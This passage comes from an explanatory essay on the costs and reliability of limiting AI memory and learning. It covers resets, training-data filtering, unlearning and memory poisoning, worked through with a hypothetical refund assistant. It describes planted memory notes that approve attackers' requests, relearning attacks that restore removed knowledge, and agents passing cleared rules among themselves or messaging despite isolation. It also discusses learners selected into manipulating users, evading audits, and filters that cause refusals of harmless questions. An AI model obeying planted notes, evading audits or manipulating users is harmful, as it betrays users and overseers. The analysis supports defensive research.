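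These models are small by current standards, and LLaMA2-7B is old. Developers of larger models may already mix safety examples into later training. Still, the results show that training on harmless data doesn't have to weaken a model's refusals, at least when the developer controls the training and accepts some loss of ability.

Rehearsal provides less reassurance about misevolution, because it preserves only what the developer thought to store. A collection of refusals to help with weapons or fraud would not stop the refund assistant from learning to give away money, because neither the original training nor the stored examples covered that mistake. The shop would have to notice the problem and then write its own examples, such as a polite refusal to refund a dropped kettle. Shao and colleagues also had much less success repairing a model after self-training. Additional safety training raised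 its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

### Planted memories

An attacker can also teach an agent something false. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, an article by one of the researchers who studied the problem, compares an agent's memory to an employee's notebook. Someone secretly writes in it that requests from a certain person are already approved. The employee works normally until that person makes a request, then checks the notebook and trusts the entry.

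Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a co-author examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, following each agent's behaviour over several steps. In some attacks, the agent behaved almost normally for much of the interaction before the effect appeared. Checking one step at a time could miss attacks that changed the agent slowly or took effect only in a particular situation.

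A one-off test before release cannot detect a memory that an attacker plants afterwards. A later test may also miss it, because the memory has no effect until something relevant comes up. If a planted note affects only one conversation in 5,000, a test of 500 randomly chosen conversations has about a 10% chance of including any of the affected ones.

Researchers have few ways to measure progress against such attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. Chu describes how a misleading document could enter an agent's memory during an ordinary web search and influence an unrelated session weeks later, without anything looking unusual at either point. One author classified all the papers. The survey also left out most unpublished industry work, so companies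 may have better tests and defences than it suggests.

Chu also argues that a safeguard on one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. A filter on customers' messages, for example, will not find a false note that is already in the refund assistant's memory, so the memory needs its own protection. The shop could record where each note came from, require a manager's approval before a customer's claim becomes a rule, and keep old copies of the memory so that it can restore one from before the attack. It could also repeat its safety tests with the assistant's current memory instead of an empty one. For decisions such as large refunds, the assistant should check the payments database, because a note claiming that someone has already approved the payment is what an attacker would plant.

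Regularly clearing the assistant's memory also helps, because it removes any planted notes. If the shop does this every Sunday night, a planted note lasts at most a week. But the shop also loses everything useful that the assistant learned that week, and the attacker can try again on Monday.

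## How much ability does a limit cost?

A weekly reset erases the refund assistant's notes, such as which couriers are slow. This loss may matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether later work needs the information and how easily the assistant can get it again. In very simple tasks, researchers can calculate exactly how much forgetting reduces performance.

### One bit of memory

*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) tested learning agents in a T-shaped maze. A sign at the entrance shows whether the goal is to the north or the south. The agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where it can no longer see the sign and must turn north or south. The goal's position is random, so an agent without memory can only guess and is right half the time. One bit of memory, enough to record "north" or "south", makes a perfect score possible. A correct turn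 earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.1, so guessing earns an average of 1.95 points instead of 4.

The agent also has to learn that the sign matters, which is harder when the corridor is long. Bakker compared three designs. The one with a single memory switch did worst, even though the task only requires remembering one bit. The best, a type of neural network designed to retain information over long gaps, learned the task in every run with corridors of up to 50 steps.

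An unreliable memory can make an agent slower instead of less accurate. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulated a similar maze in which the agent had to go and look at an object to find out which end was correct. The agent learned to look at the object for longer when it had a 40% chance of losing its memory, and to go back and check when the chance was 70%. With no memory at all, it guessed without looking.

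Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed how large the loss can be in general. They studied memoryless policies, which choose each action using only what the agent can see at that moment. Their example works like a machine with two buttons, only one of which is correct at any time. Pressing the correct button gives a reward of R and makes the other button correct. Pressing the wrong button gives a penalty of R and changes nothing. The machine looks the same whichever button is correct.

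Suppose R is £10 and the agent presses a button 100 times:

| What the agent does | Total |
|---|---|
| Sees which button is correct | £1,000 |
| Remembers its last press and alternates | At least £980 |
| Presses at random | £0 on average |
| Always presses the same button | At most −£980 |

Pressing at random is the best an agent can do without memory. Over an unlimited number of presses, with each future payment worth γ times the one before it (γ is less than 1), it falls short of an agent that can see the correct button by:

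R / (1 − γ)

This gap grows without limit as R grows, so we can't guarantee in general that hiding a little information from an agent will reduce its performance only a little. In this example, though, remembering the last button recovers nearly all of the lost performance.

On many tasks, removing memory lowers performance less. *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (2016) cites earlier work in which memoryless policies that include some randomness were close to the best possible in many settings. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a large benchmark in which memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible score on 60% of the problems and fell further short on the rest.

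*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared small learning agents with and without memory on tasks including mazes, simulated robots and a version of Battleship. In the Battleship task, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit, so without memory it can't tell which squares it has already tried. Agents with memory did better on all the tasks, but not as well as agents that received more complete information directly. The researchers chose tasks where more information helps, so the results do not show how often ordinary work needs memory. They also do not show how large the effect would be in a language model, which starts with far more general knowledge.

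### How little memory a task needs

A developer who wants to limit memory without losing much ability needs to know how little memory is enough. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works this out for agents that copy an expert. In one task, a robot sees one signal for which side of an object to grasp and another for where to put it, then has to wait. Each signal has two equally likely values, so there are four combinations, and the robot needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits of memory. After the grasp it needs only 1 bit, and after putting the object down it needs none.

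They define the requirement as:

Memory needed = H(Γ | O)

O is what the agent can see now, and Γ groups past events that call for the same behaviour from now on. H is entropy, which here measures how much the agent still has to remember about the group once it has seen O. The formula requires these groups to be consistent with one another, as they are in the robot task. The robot doesn't have to remember a signal that it will see again before needing it.

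A task can require little information even when there is a lot to know. In another task, a robot arm moved an object with one of 512 possible masses, and the expert chose the same actions whatever the mass. The trained agent carried only 0.03 bits of information during the grasp. When the researchers also trained agents to identify the mass, which was useless for the task, the amount rose to as much as 8.71 bits.

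This approach suggests a limit that wouldn't reduce the refund assistant's ability much. While a case is open, the assistant needs a record of what the customer has complained about and what it has promised her. It doesn't need to remember whether it has paid her, because it can check the payments database. It also doesn't need the notes on her family and emotional state that some memory systems collect. The shop could delete the record of each case when the case closes.

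However, Li and colleagues knew exactly what the expert would do, whereas a shop can't list in advance everything that will matter. If thirty kettles from the same batch break, that suggests a fault, but each break may look like an accident on its own. If the assistant deletes each case before anyone compares them, nobody may notice the pattern. Li and colleagues' agents also had trouble learning what to keep. In one benchmark, none of the 32 runs that required remembering two or three bits over a delay of 100 steps met the researchers' standard.

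Some information becomes harmful if an agent keeps relying on it. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the T-maze into an endless series of corridors, each with a new sign, so the agent has to replace the old instruction every time. A shop has the same problem when its returns policy changes. Deleting the old policy removes no useful ability and may prevent mistakes.

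### The cost of relearning

Suppose an agent needs three hours to learn its way around a company's codebase, and each job then takes an hour. If it resets after every job, 20 jobs take 20 × (3 + 1) = 80 hours. If it keeps what it has learned, they take 3 + 20 = 23 hours, so resetting makes the work take about three and a half times as long.

Less frequent resets cost much less. With n jobs, a learning time of L, a job time of J and a reset after every k jobs, the total is:

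Time = nJ + (n / k) × L

(Round n / k up to a whole number.) For the 20 jobs, this gives:

| Reset | Total time |
|---|---|
| After every job | 80 hours |
| After every 5 jobs | 32 hours |
| After every 10 jobs | 26 hours |
| Never | 23 hours |

Resetting once, halfway through, adds only three hours. It also shortens the time in which a harmful note can affect later work, although a note written just after a reset can still affect nine more jobs.

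The company could also have the agent write a guide during its first three hours, then have an engineer approve it. If the agent can read the guide in 15 minutes after each reset, the 20 jobs take 27 hours and 45 minutes, plus the engineer's time. The guide is a form of memory, so it can still contain an error or an attack, but the company knows exactly what the agent will carry into the next job.

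These figures depend on the ratio of learning time to working time. If an agent could read the codebase in three minutes, resetting after every job would add less than an hour in total across the 20 jobs. Faster models may therefore lose less from a reset than slower ones. But reading the code again can't recover everything. An agent may have spent an afternoon learning that one test fails at random, or that the team tried an obvious repair last year and had to undo it. If nobody wrote this down, the agent may spend another afternoon relearning it after the reset.

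### What amnesia suggests

DeChant's concern about episodic memory rests partly on research that links it to planning, imagination, problem solving and decision making in people. If the same is true of machines, limiting episodic memory could make an agent worse at tasks that seem unrelated to its history.

Some of this evidence comes from people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for forming memories of events. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked five such patients and ten similar people without amnesia to imagine ten scenes, including a beach, a museum and a possible Christmas event. The patients' descriptions averaged 27.5 out of 60 for richness, compared with 45.1 for the others. The patients also tended to imagine a collection of separate images instead of one coherent place.

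*Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) reports that a later study found the same problem in seven other patients. It also describes HM, a patient whose brain surgery left him unable to form new memories of events. When asked what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial." Patients with hippocampal damage can also have trouble learning from results. In a card game described in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they did not learn to prefer the decks that paid off, even without a delay between choices.

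The link between memory and imagination has exceptions, however. One of the five patients in the 2007 study had severe amnesia but could imagine scenes as well as people without amnesia could. *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* cites three further studies in which patients with hippocampal damage described imagined experiences in normal detail, including *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future* (Squire, van der Horst and colleagues, 2010). Amnesia also leaves some kinds of reasoning intact. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014), patients did about as well as other people at working out how events might have gone differently.

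It's also unclear whether these patients imagine poorly because they lack memories. Hassabis and colleagues suggest instead that the hippocampus provides the spatial setting for remembered and imagined scenes, so damage to it harms both memory and imagination. A reset doesn't damage an AI system in this way, so the refund assistant can describe a beach as well after a reset as before.

People who have had amnesia since childhood may be a closer comparison. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) studied one of them, Jon, in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*. In their review, Mullally and Maguire say that such people can still imagine scenes, though with effort, and may use general knowledge to do so. A frozen language model without notes is in a similar position, so the amnesia research is weak evidence that resets will damage a model's general ability to plan or imagine. Resets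 are more likely to harm plans that depend on past experience, such as choosing a courier after three have been late.

### Models that update their own weights

A model that updates its weights could turn experience into a lasting skill instead of having to reread its notes. A 2026 opinion column in Mint gives the example of a law firm whose model would learn from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to a junior lawyer's draft. Over time, the model would come to reflect the judgement of the firm's best lawyers.

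*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It introduced a method called SEAL, in which a model writes a "self-edit" that can contain new training material and training settings. Software trains a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests it. If the copy answers correctly, the training process rewards the model for writing that kind of self-edit.

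SEAL reports a success rate of 72.5% on puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver has to work out a pattern from a few examples in coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Mint's column says that a model with a billion weights went from solving none of the puzzles to more than 70%. But the researchers used only 11 puzzles for training and eight for testing. Most ARC puzzles were too hard for the small model, so they chose ones it could solve with the best possible training settings.

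They then generated five self-edits for each of the eight test puzzles and tried each one separately, so the 72.5% rate means 29 successes in 40 attempts. The result shows that a model can learn to write useful training material for itself, but it is weak evidence of how the method would do on ARC as a whole, and much weaker evidence of how it would do in a law firm.

In a separate test described in Mint, a larger model learned more from notes it wrote itself than from notes by GPT-4.1, then a leading OpenAI model. However, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, did not use the larger model from the MIT study because earlier models in the same family often failed to produce usable self-edits in its experiments. The method seems to require a model that is already fairly capable.

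Google has tried to build learning into the model's design. Its Titans design, first published in December 2024, places a small memory module beside a larger frozen model. According to Transformer, the module adjusts its own weights in real time when it receives surprising input. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, extends the idea by having different parts of a network learn at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones learn more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change.

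Google tested this approach in a prototype called Hope. According to IBM's article on the work, Hope predicted text better than a standard model and scored higher on common-sense reasoning tests. It also did better than some rival designs at finding a specific detail in a long text. These improvements are useful, but none of the tests measured whether a system got better at a real job over several months. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said the results did not solve the problem of forgetting, but suggested that learning at several speeds could reduce it.

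Designs like these could reduce how much ability some limits take away. If the fast-learning part is separate, an operator might be able to reset it without retraining the rest of the model. The operator would still have to find out whether the fast part had learned anything harmful, and weights are much harder to read than notes.

### Can a frozen model become general?

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' inability to learn continually a "huge huge problem". He considered it a major obstacle to general AI that researchers would not solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast several months later. According to Transformer, the ability matters so much for work because employees are valuable largely for how they build on what they have already learned.

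Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems." Sholto Douglas, a researcher, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Others doubt that models need continual learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger models using existing methods to produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models could transform the world even if they never learned continually and stayed at about their current level.

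The evidence from 2026 gives each side some support. Mint's column said AI companies had still not released models that update their own weights in use. Its author guessed that safety concerns were the main reason, but forgetting is at least as plausible an explanation. Products have moved toward learning in use, with assistants that revise their own notes and Cursor's five-hour training cycle. These may satisfy a loose reading of Douglas's prediction, but not one that requires the model's weights to change as it works.

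Models with frozen weights have become much more capable. METR, which tests AI agents, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. Both models' weights were frozen while they worked, so these results are strong evidence that a model can do long, difficult tasks without learning continually.

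METR's result is weaker evidence against Patel's view because the tasks are largely self-contained. A model can do well on them without spending months getting to know a particular company, its customers and its habits. It could complete a 16-hour programming task and still be a poor replacement for an employee who has been at the company for five years.

The improvement also took place between releases, when developers were free to train new models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had the same one-hour figure in 2026. METR's results therefore suggest that freezing each model after release sacrifices little ability as long as developers keep releasing better ones. A ban on all further training, however, would have prevented the improvement altogether.

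Memory limits can still reduce an agent's ability to finish long tasks, because it needs a record of its progress, whether in its context window, in notes or in the files it is working on. Resetting the agent and its workspace halfway through a 16-hour task may erase everything it has done. For long tasks, it makes more sense to reset between tasks than on a fixed schedule.

### Who pays if only some developers accept a limit?

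A reset that makes the 20 jobs take 80 hours instead of 23 is much harder to sell if a competitor doesn't use it. Suppose two companies rent out coding agents at £50 an hour. The jobs cost £4,000 from the company that resets after every job and £1,150 from the one that never does. The first company can charge its customers the difference, pay it out of its own profits or give up the reset.

A cheaper limit is more likely to be worth its price. Resetting the agent after every ten jobs raises the price of the work to £1,300, £150 more than never resetting. Suppose an agent that never resets has a 10% chance of causing a £5,000 accident during the work, and resetting halves that chance. Resetting then prevents £250 of damage on average, so it is worth the extra £150.

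Whether the customer will pay for the reset depends on who would suffer the damage. If she would bear all of it, the reset saves her £250 on average, so she has a good reason to pay £150 for it. If half the damage would fall on other people, such as those whose private records the agent might leak, the reset saves her only £125, and she does better with the agent that never resets. The careful developer then loses a sale, and outsiders bear part of the additional risk without agreeing to it.

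If every developer had to use the reset, customers would pay the additional £150 and no developer would lose business to a less careful one. The competition objection to stunting and artificial stupidity therefore applies most strongly to expensive limits that mainly protect outsiders. Developers can keep a limit that protects the buyer even in a competitive market. For example, the shop that uses the refund assistant would lose its own money if the assistant learned to give away refunds, so it may prefer one that behaves the same way every day.

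A limit can also become harder to adopt over time. A law firm whose model has learned from its partners for three years would lose all of that learning by switching to a frozen model. Developers now face little competitive pressure to stop freezing their models, because their leading rivals freeze theirs too. That would change if one of them released a model that learned well on the job. Developers who kept theirs frozen would then have to persuade customers that predictability was worth more than the ability to learn from experience.

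## Do the limits hold?

A limit is worth the loss of ability only if it still works once people are using the system. A developer can keep a subject out of a model's weights, but the model can still read about it in its context window. An operator can clear an agent's notes but leave the same information in a shared file.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering means removing documents on a dangerous subject before training a model on the rest. Training sets can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to choose which ones to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on fairly harmless biology that has some bearing on biological weapons. Their software kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two words from a list of specialist terms. A small language model could then check the others and keep those that were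 not really about the subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The strictest filter removed every document that the word list flagged, without a check by the language model, which cut 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training.

A model could score 46% on the standard four-option test of knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which a model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

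The filtered models' ignorance also withstood up to 10,000 further training steps (adjustments of the weights) on 300 million tokens about the withheld subject, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity when the subject comes up.

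The filter gave no protection when the missing facts were in the context window. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the abstracts because they could still use a text on a subject they had not been trained on. Circuit breaking made the abstracts harder to use, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both retraining and text supplied in the context window.

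O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the text herself may gain little from a model that does it for her. A capable agent might still save her a lot of work by combining and explaining what it finds. A model's ability to look up text weakens the limits, but O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in it, since a company could keep sensitive material in a database and open it only to users it trusts.

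### How reliable is a filter?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, and note that the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information explains the resistance. In short training runs on the same models, they were able to make the filtered model's advantage disappear.

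Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model in O'Brien's filter catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. If a collection contained 10,000 relevant documents, the filter would miss 200 and remove about 12,500 irrelevant ones along with the 9,800 it caught. Larger models learn more from each example, so the 200 missed documents may matter more as models grow.

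Removing words and phrases from training data, instead of whole documents, keeps more of the harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that short passages matter because GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. They tried to withhold medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They chose medicine because models this small are too weak to show truly dangerous abilities.

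Filtering became more effective as the models grew. After token-level filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was less effective, with an equivalent fraction of about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology but none in more distant subjects.

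Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They trained the models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen the medical tokens declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Developers who filter whole documents may therefore get a model that lacks knowledge of the dangerous subject but also refuses harmless questions.

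A filter can also remove the right text and still leave the model able to answer correctly. In *Under the Influence* (2026), researchers removed the text supporting particular facts and trained small models on the rest. Accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points. The test was multiple choice, so the models may have reached some answers by elimination. Even so, a developer still has to test the model as well as the filter.

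O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Knowledge of how people judge an AI's work is spread across almost everything people write, so filtering's success with biology is weak evidence that it could withhold human models.

### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge. Developers give it examples of what it should forget and adjust its weights until it can no longer use that material, while trying to leave everything else intact. One method trains the model to assign a low probability to the unwanted text. Another pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise whenever the subject comes up.

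Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that unlearning methods usually mask an ability and leave most of the underlying patterns in place. Restoring the ability then takes much less training than teaching it to a model that had never learned the subject.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes hidden knowledge from lost knowledge. Researchers make a model forget a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and ask about the others. If the two groups of facts are unrelated, the retraining could not have taught the model the missing answers, so any it recovers must still have been in its weights. The paper cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which leading unlearning methods had recovery rates above 88% on this kind of test.

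Results from 2026 are not much better. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested models that had been made to forget hazardous biology by one of three methods, including the paper's own. After 200 steps of retraining, nearly all the knowledge had returned. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text restored it in models treated with the two older methods.

Training on unrelated text can bring back a fact that a model has forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this mainly to the form of the sentences. For example, if a model has forgotten where a certain author was born, training on questions like "Where was she born?" about other people may restore the answer, while training on text about the author in a different format may not. If the shop made the retraining version of the refund assistant unlearn a habit of giving away money, training on the next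 month's customer messages could restore the habit, because they would closely resemble the messages that taught it.

A company that keeps the weights to itself can respond by repeating the removal. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* stored its change to the weights and added it again after retraining, which lowered the hazardous-biology scores with little downside. Nobody can do this for every downloaded copy of a model. Unlearning is therefore more useful in a frozen model behind a company's own service, where users cannot retrain it, than in one whose weights are public.

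Some newer methods resist relearning better. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed the return of forgotten material more than older methods did, but not as much as training a new model without the material. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changed how the software updates the weights, which made the material harder to extract with every unlearning method it tested. With one of those methods, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the material. But the researchers retrained each model on only a tenth of what it had forgotten, so the result does not show what a more determined effort would recover.

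### What else can go wrong with unlearning

Barez and colleagues list several open problems, including relearning and the ability of a model to rebuild a dangerous skill from harmless parts. A model that has forgotten a particular way of breaking into computers may work it out again from ordinary programming knowledge, just as Bostrom expected a superintelligence to infer a good deal from peptide chemistry. Testers who ask only about the forgotten method would not notice this.

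The same knowledge can also be dangerous in one setting and necessary in another. A security engineer needs to know about the software flaws that a criminal would exploit. A model without this knowledge might miss those flaws in code it writes, so removing the knowledge could make its work less safe.

Each removal usually damages the model's other abilities slightly, and the damage accumulates because the next removal starts from the damaged model. If every removal reduced a model's remaining performance by 1%, 50 removals would leave about 61% of the original (0.99⁵⁰). Barez and colleagues also warn that unlearning can interact badly with other safety measures, and that researchers lack reliable ways to predict these side effects.

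They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a person's records are specific items a developer can identify. Even there, success is hard to define. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *AI model disgorgement*, point out that forgetting an example is different from getting it wrong. A model that forgets a photograph of a dog should still recognise the animal as a dog, because a model that had never seen the photograph would do so. They also warn that forcing a model to fail on certain examples can draw attention to them. Training a new model without the data guarantees that the data had no effect on it, while unlearning can at best make a remaining effect improbable.

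### Building a model for later removal

Developers can make training data easier to remove by planning for it. Achille and colleagues describe systems that divide the data among separate smaller models and combine their answers. To remove some of the data, the developer drops or retrains the small model that learned from it. Dividing the data more finely reduces the work needed for each removal, but usually makes the combined system slower and less accurate.

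Shilov and colleagues tried something similar inside a single network. They set aside a small share of the weights for biology. Text that a classifier had labelled as biology could change only those weights, and they trained the model on other subjects with those weights switched off. After training, they set the biology weights to zero. Text the classifier was unsure about could change any weight. In a test on stories in two languages, however, unlabelled text in the unwanted language mostly changed the weights set aside for that language. Labelling mistakes therefore did less damage than they do when a filter removes the text before training.

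The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it took to bring its knowledge of biology back to normal:

| Method | Text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment as well | 92 million tokens |
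| Confining biology to removable weights | 92 million tokens |

Removable weights lasted as long as the strict filter and did less harm to other knowledge, though training needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. The model was tiny by current standards. The method also shared the filter's main weakness, because deleting weights does not stop a model from reading a biology paper that someone gives it.

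### What a reset leaves behind

Resets avoid the difficulty of removing something from the weights, since an operator can delete the notes. But the system can recover some of the deleted information from outside sources. The refund assistant can reconstruct part of what happened on Monday from the payments database, and customers can tell it what it promised them.

An agent can also regain cleared information from other agents. Suppose the shop also runs a stock assistant and a delivery assistant, and each night it clears the memory of one of the three, in turn. On Monday the refund assistant decides to stop asking for photographs of broken goods and tells the other two. The shop clears the refund assistant's memory that night, but on Tuesday the stock assistant mentions the new rule, and the refund assistant adopts it again. The rule can survive indefinitely, even though no agent keeps its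 memory for more than three days.

Clearing all three agents on the same night would break this chain if the shop also cleared the messages between them and any shared files. But the shop would first have to know that the agents could communicate. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

An operator should therefore test a reset by watching what the agent does afterwards. The shop could put a harmless made-up rule in the assistant's notes, clear them, and check over the next few days whether the assistant follows the rule. If it does, a copy has survived somewhere. If it doesn't, the shop has learned only that this rule did not survive the reset.

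### Learners that care only about the present

A trace is less worrying if the system has no incentive to leave one. Some researchers have tried to build learners that optimise only the result of their current action, and so should gain nothing from shaping the future in their own favour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this is harder to guarantee than it seems.

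Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news recommender that scores well by predicting what people will click. It can raise its score by learning to predict better or by making its audience easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers with varied tastes. The second strategy raises the score only later, so a learner trained to maximize only its immediate score should not pursue it. They call the incentive to change the audience "hidden" when a learner does not act on it.

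They checked whether it stayed hidden with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. But defecting scores higher in the current round, whatever happened in the previous one, so a learner that maximizes only its current score should defect. In a second test, a learner has to predict two random numbers, and a deliberately bad guess about one makes the other easier to predict in the next round.

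Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer process that trained many learners side by side, regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varied their learning settings. In large groups, the learners often began to give up immediate reward for later reward. Those that happened to cooperate had benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the outer process copied them. In the dilemma, each learner had a single adjustable number, which set its chance of defecting. A learner that simple cannot plan, so the selection alone produced the preparation for the future.

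One common learning method failed in three of five runs even without an outer process, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last choice, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the reward for having cooperated before, and the method wrongly attributed that reward to the current choice.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, in which learners rotate among several copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now for more later, the later reward goes to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to its ordinary level in both tests, although in one setting with ten learners, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

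The limit did not work in a simulated news service. The outer process made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change readers, it cannot show how strong the effect is in a real service.

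These learners are very different from modern language models, and the study is best read as an early warning about selection. Developers of chat assistants can unintentionally create a similar outer process. Suppose a company tries several frozen versions of an assistant for three months each and keeps the one whose users return most often. No version learns during the trial, but the company may select one that makes people dependent on it. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, models learned to manipulate susceptible simulated users, which suggests that language models can learn to influence people when training rewards the results.

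Context swapping would be hard to apply here. A company can assign each user to a different version every day, so that no version gets the full benefit of the habits it encourages. But if all the versions encourage the same habit, each benefits from the others' effect on users, and the company would see only that people were using its product more.

### Is an agent's own history easier to withhold?

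Context swapping works by separating a learner from the later effects of its actions. DeChant's claim that an agent's own history is easier to withhold than public knowledge relies on a similar separation.

The results on filtering and unlearning support the comparison. A model trained on filtered data can use a biology paper as soon as it finds one, and an unlearned model may recover its knowledge after a little training. But an assistant that has no memory of a refund it paid on Monday can't find out about it from a website.

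However, DeChant says the claim applies only if people can read the agent's memories, delete them and detach them from the rest of the system, and the agent cannot edit them. A store of written notes can meet these conditions. The retraining version of the refund assistant does not, because its experience has gone into its weights, and removing that experience would require unlearning. Designs that learn continually while in use would have the same problem.

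Deleting a record also does not stop an agent from working out what was in it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) studies agents that reveal sensitive connections between information from separate sessions, even though nobody stated those connections. A user might ask an assistant to move a hospital appointment one week and to explain sick pay the next. If she later deletes the chat about the hospital, the assistant may still be able to guess that she had an appointment there from a note about sick pay and a gap in her calendar.

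The researchers tried having a second model edit each answer before the user saw it. Across six memory systems, this cut the number of answers that revealed a complete connection by about 99%, but the assistants also refused legitimate requests more often. The editing model had exact information about what each answer was allowed to reveal. In ordinary use, someone would have to decide that in advance for connections nobody has noticed yet.

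DeChant's comparison therefore holds for an agent with a separate memory store and little access to records of its work, but few useful agents are that isolated. The refund assistant needs access to the payments database, so its operator can hide the reason for a past payment from it more easily than the payment itself.

A developer can more easily withhold the history of an agent's safety tests from it, by running them in a separate environment with invented customers and then deleting everything. That would help with DeChant's concern that an agent could use memories of past audits to evade later ones. The developer would still have to keep the test records out of later training data, and an agent with web access could read any detailed account of the tests that the developer published.

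## Does human oversight need the AI to remember?

Clearing the refund assistant's memory can hide information from the manager as well as from the assistant. Suppose she learns on Friday that it paid a customer £40 on Monday for a kettle he had dropped, and she asks it why. The payments database shows the amount and the time. But the shop has cleared the conversation, so the assistant has no record of what the customer said or which notes it had read. It can only guess, and a language model's guess may sound as confident as an accurate report.

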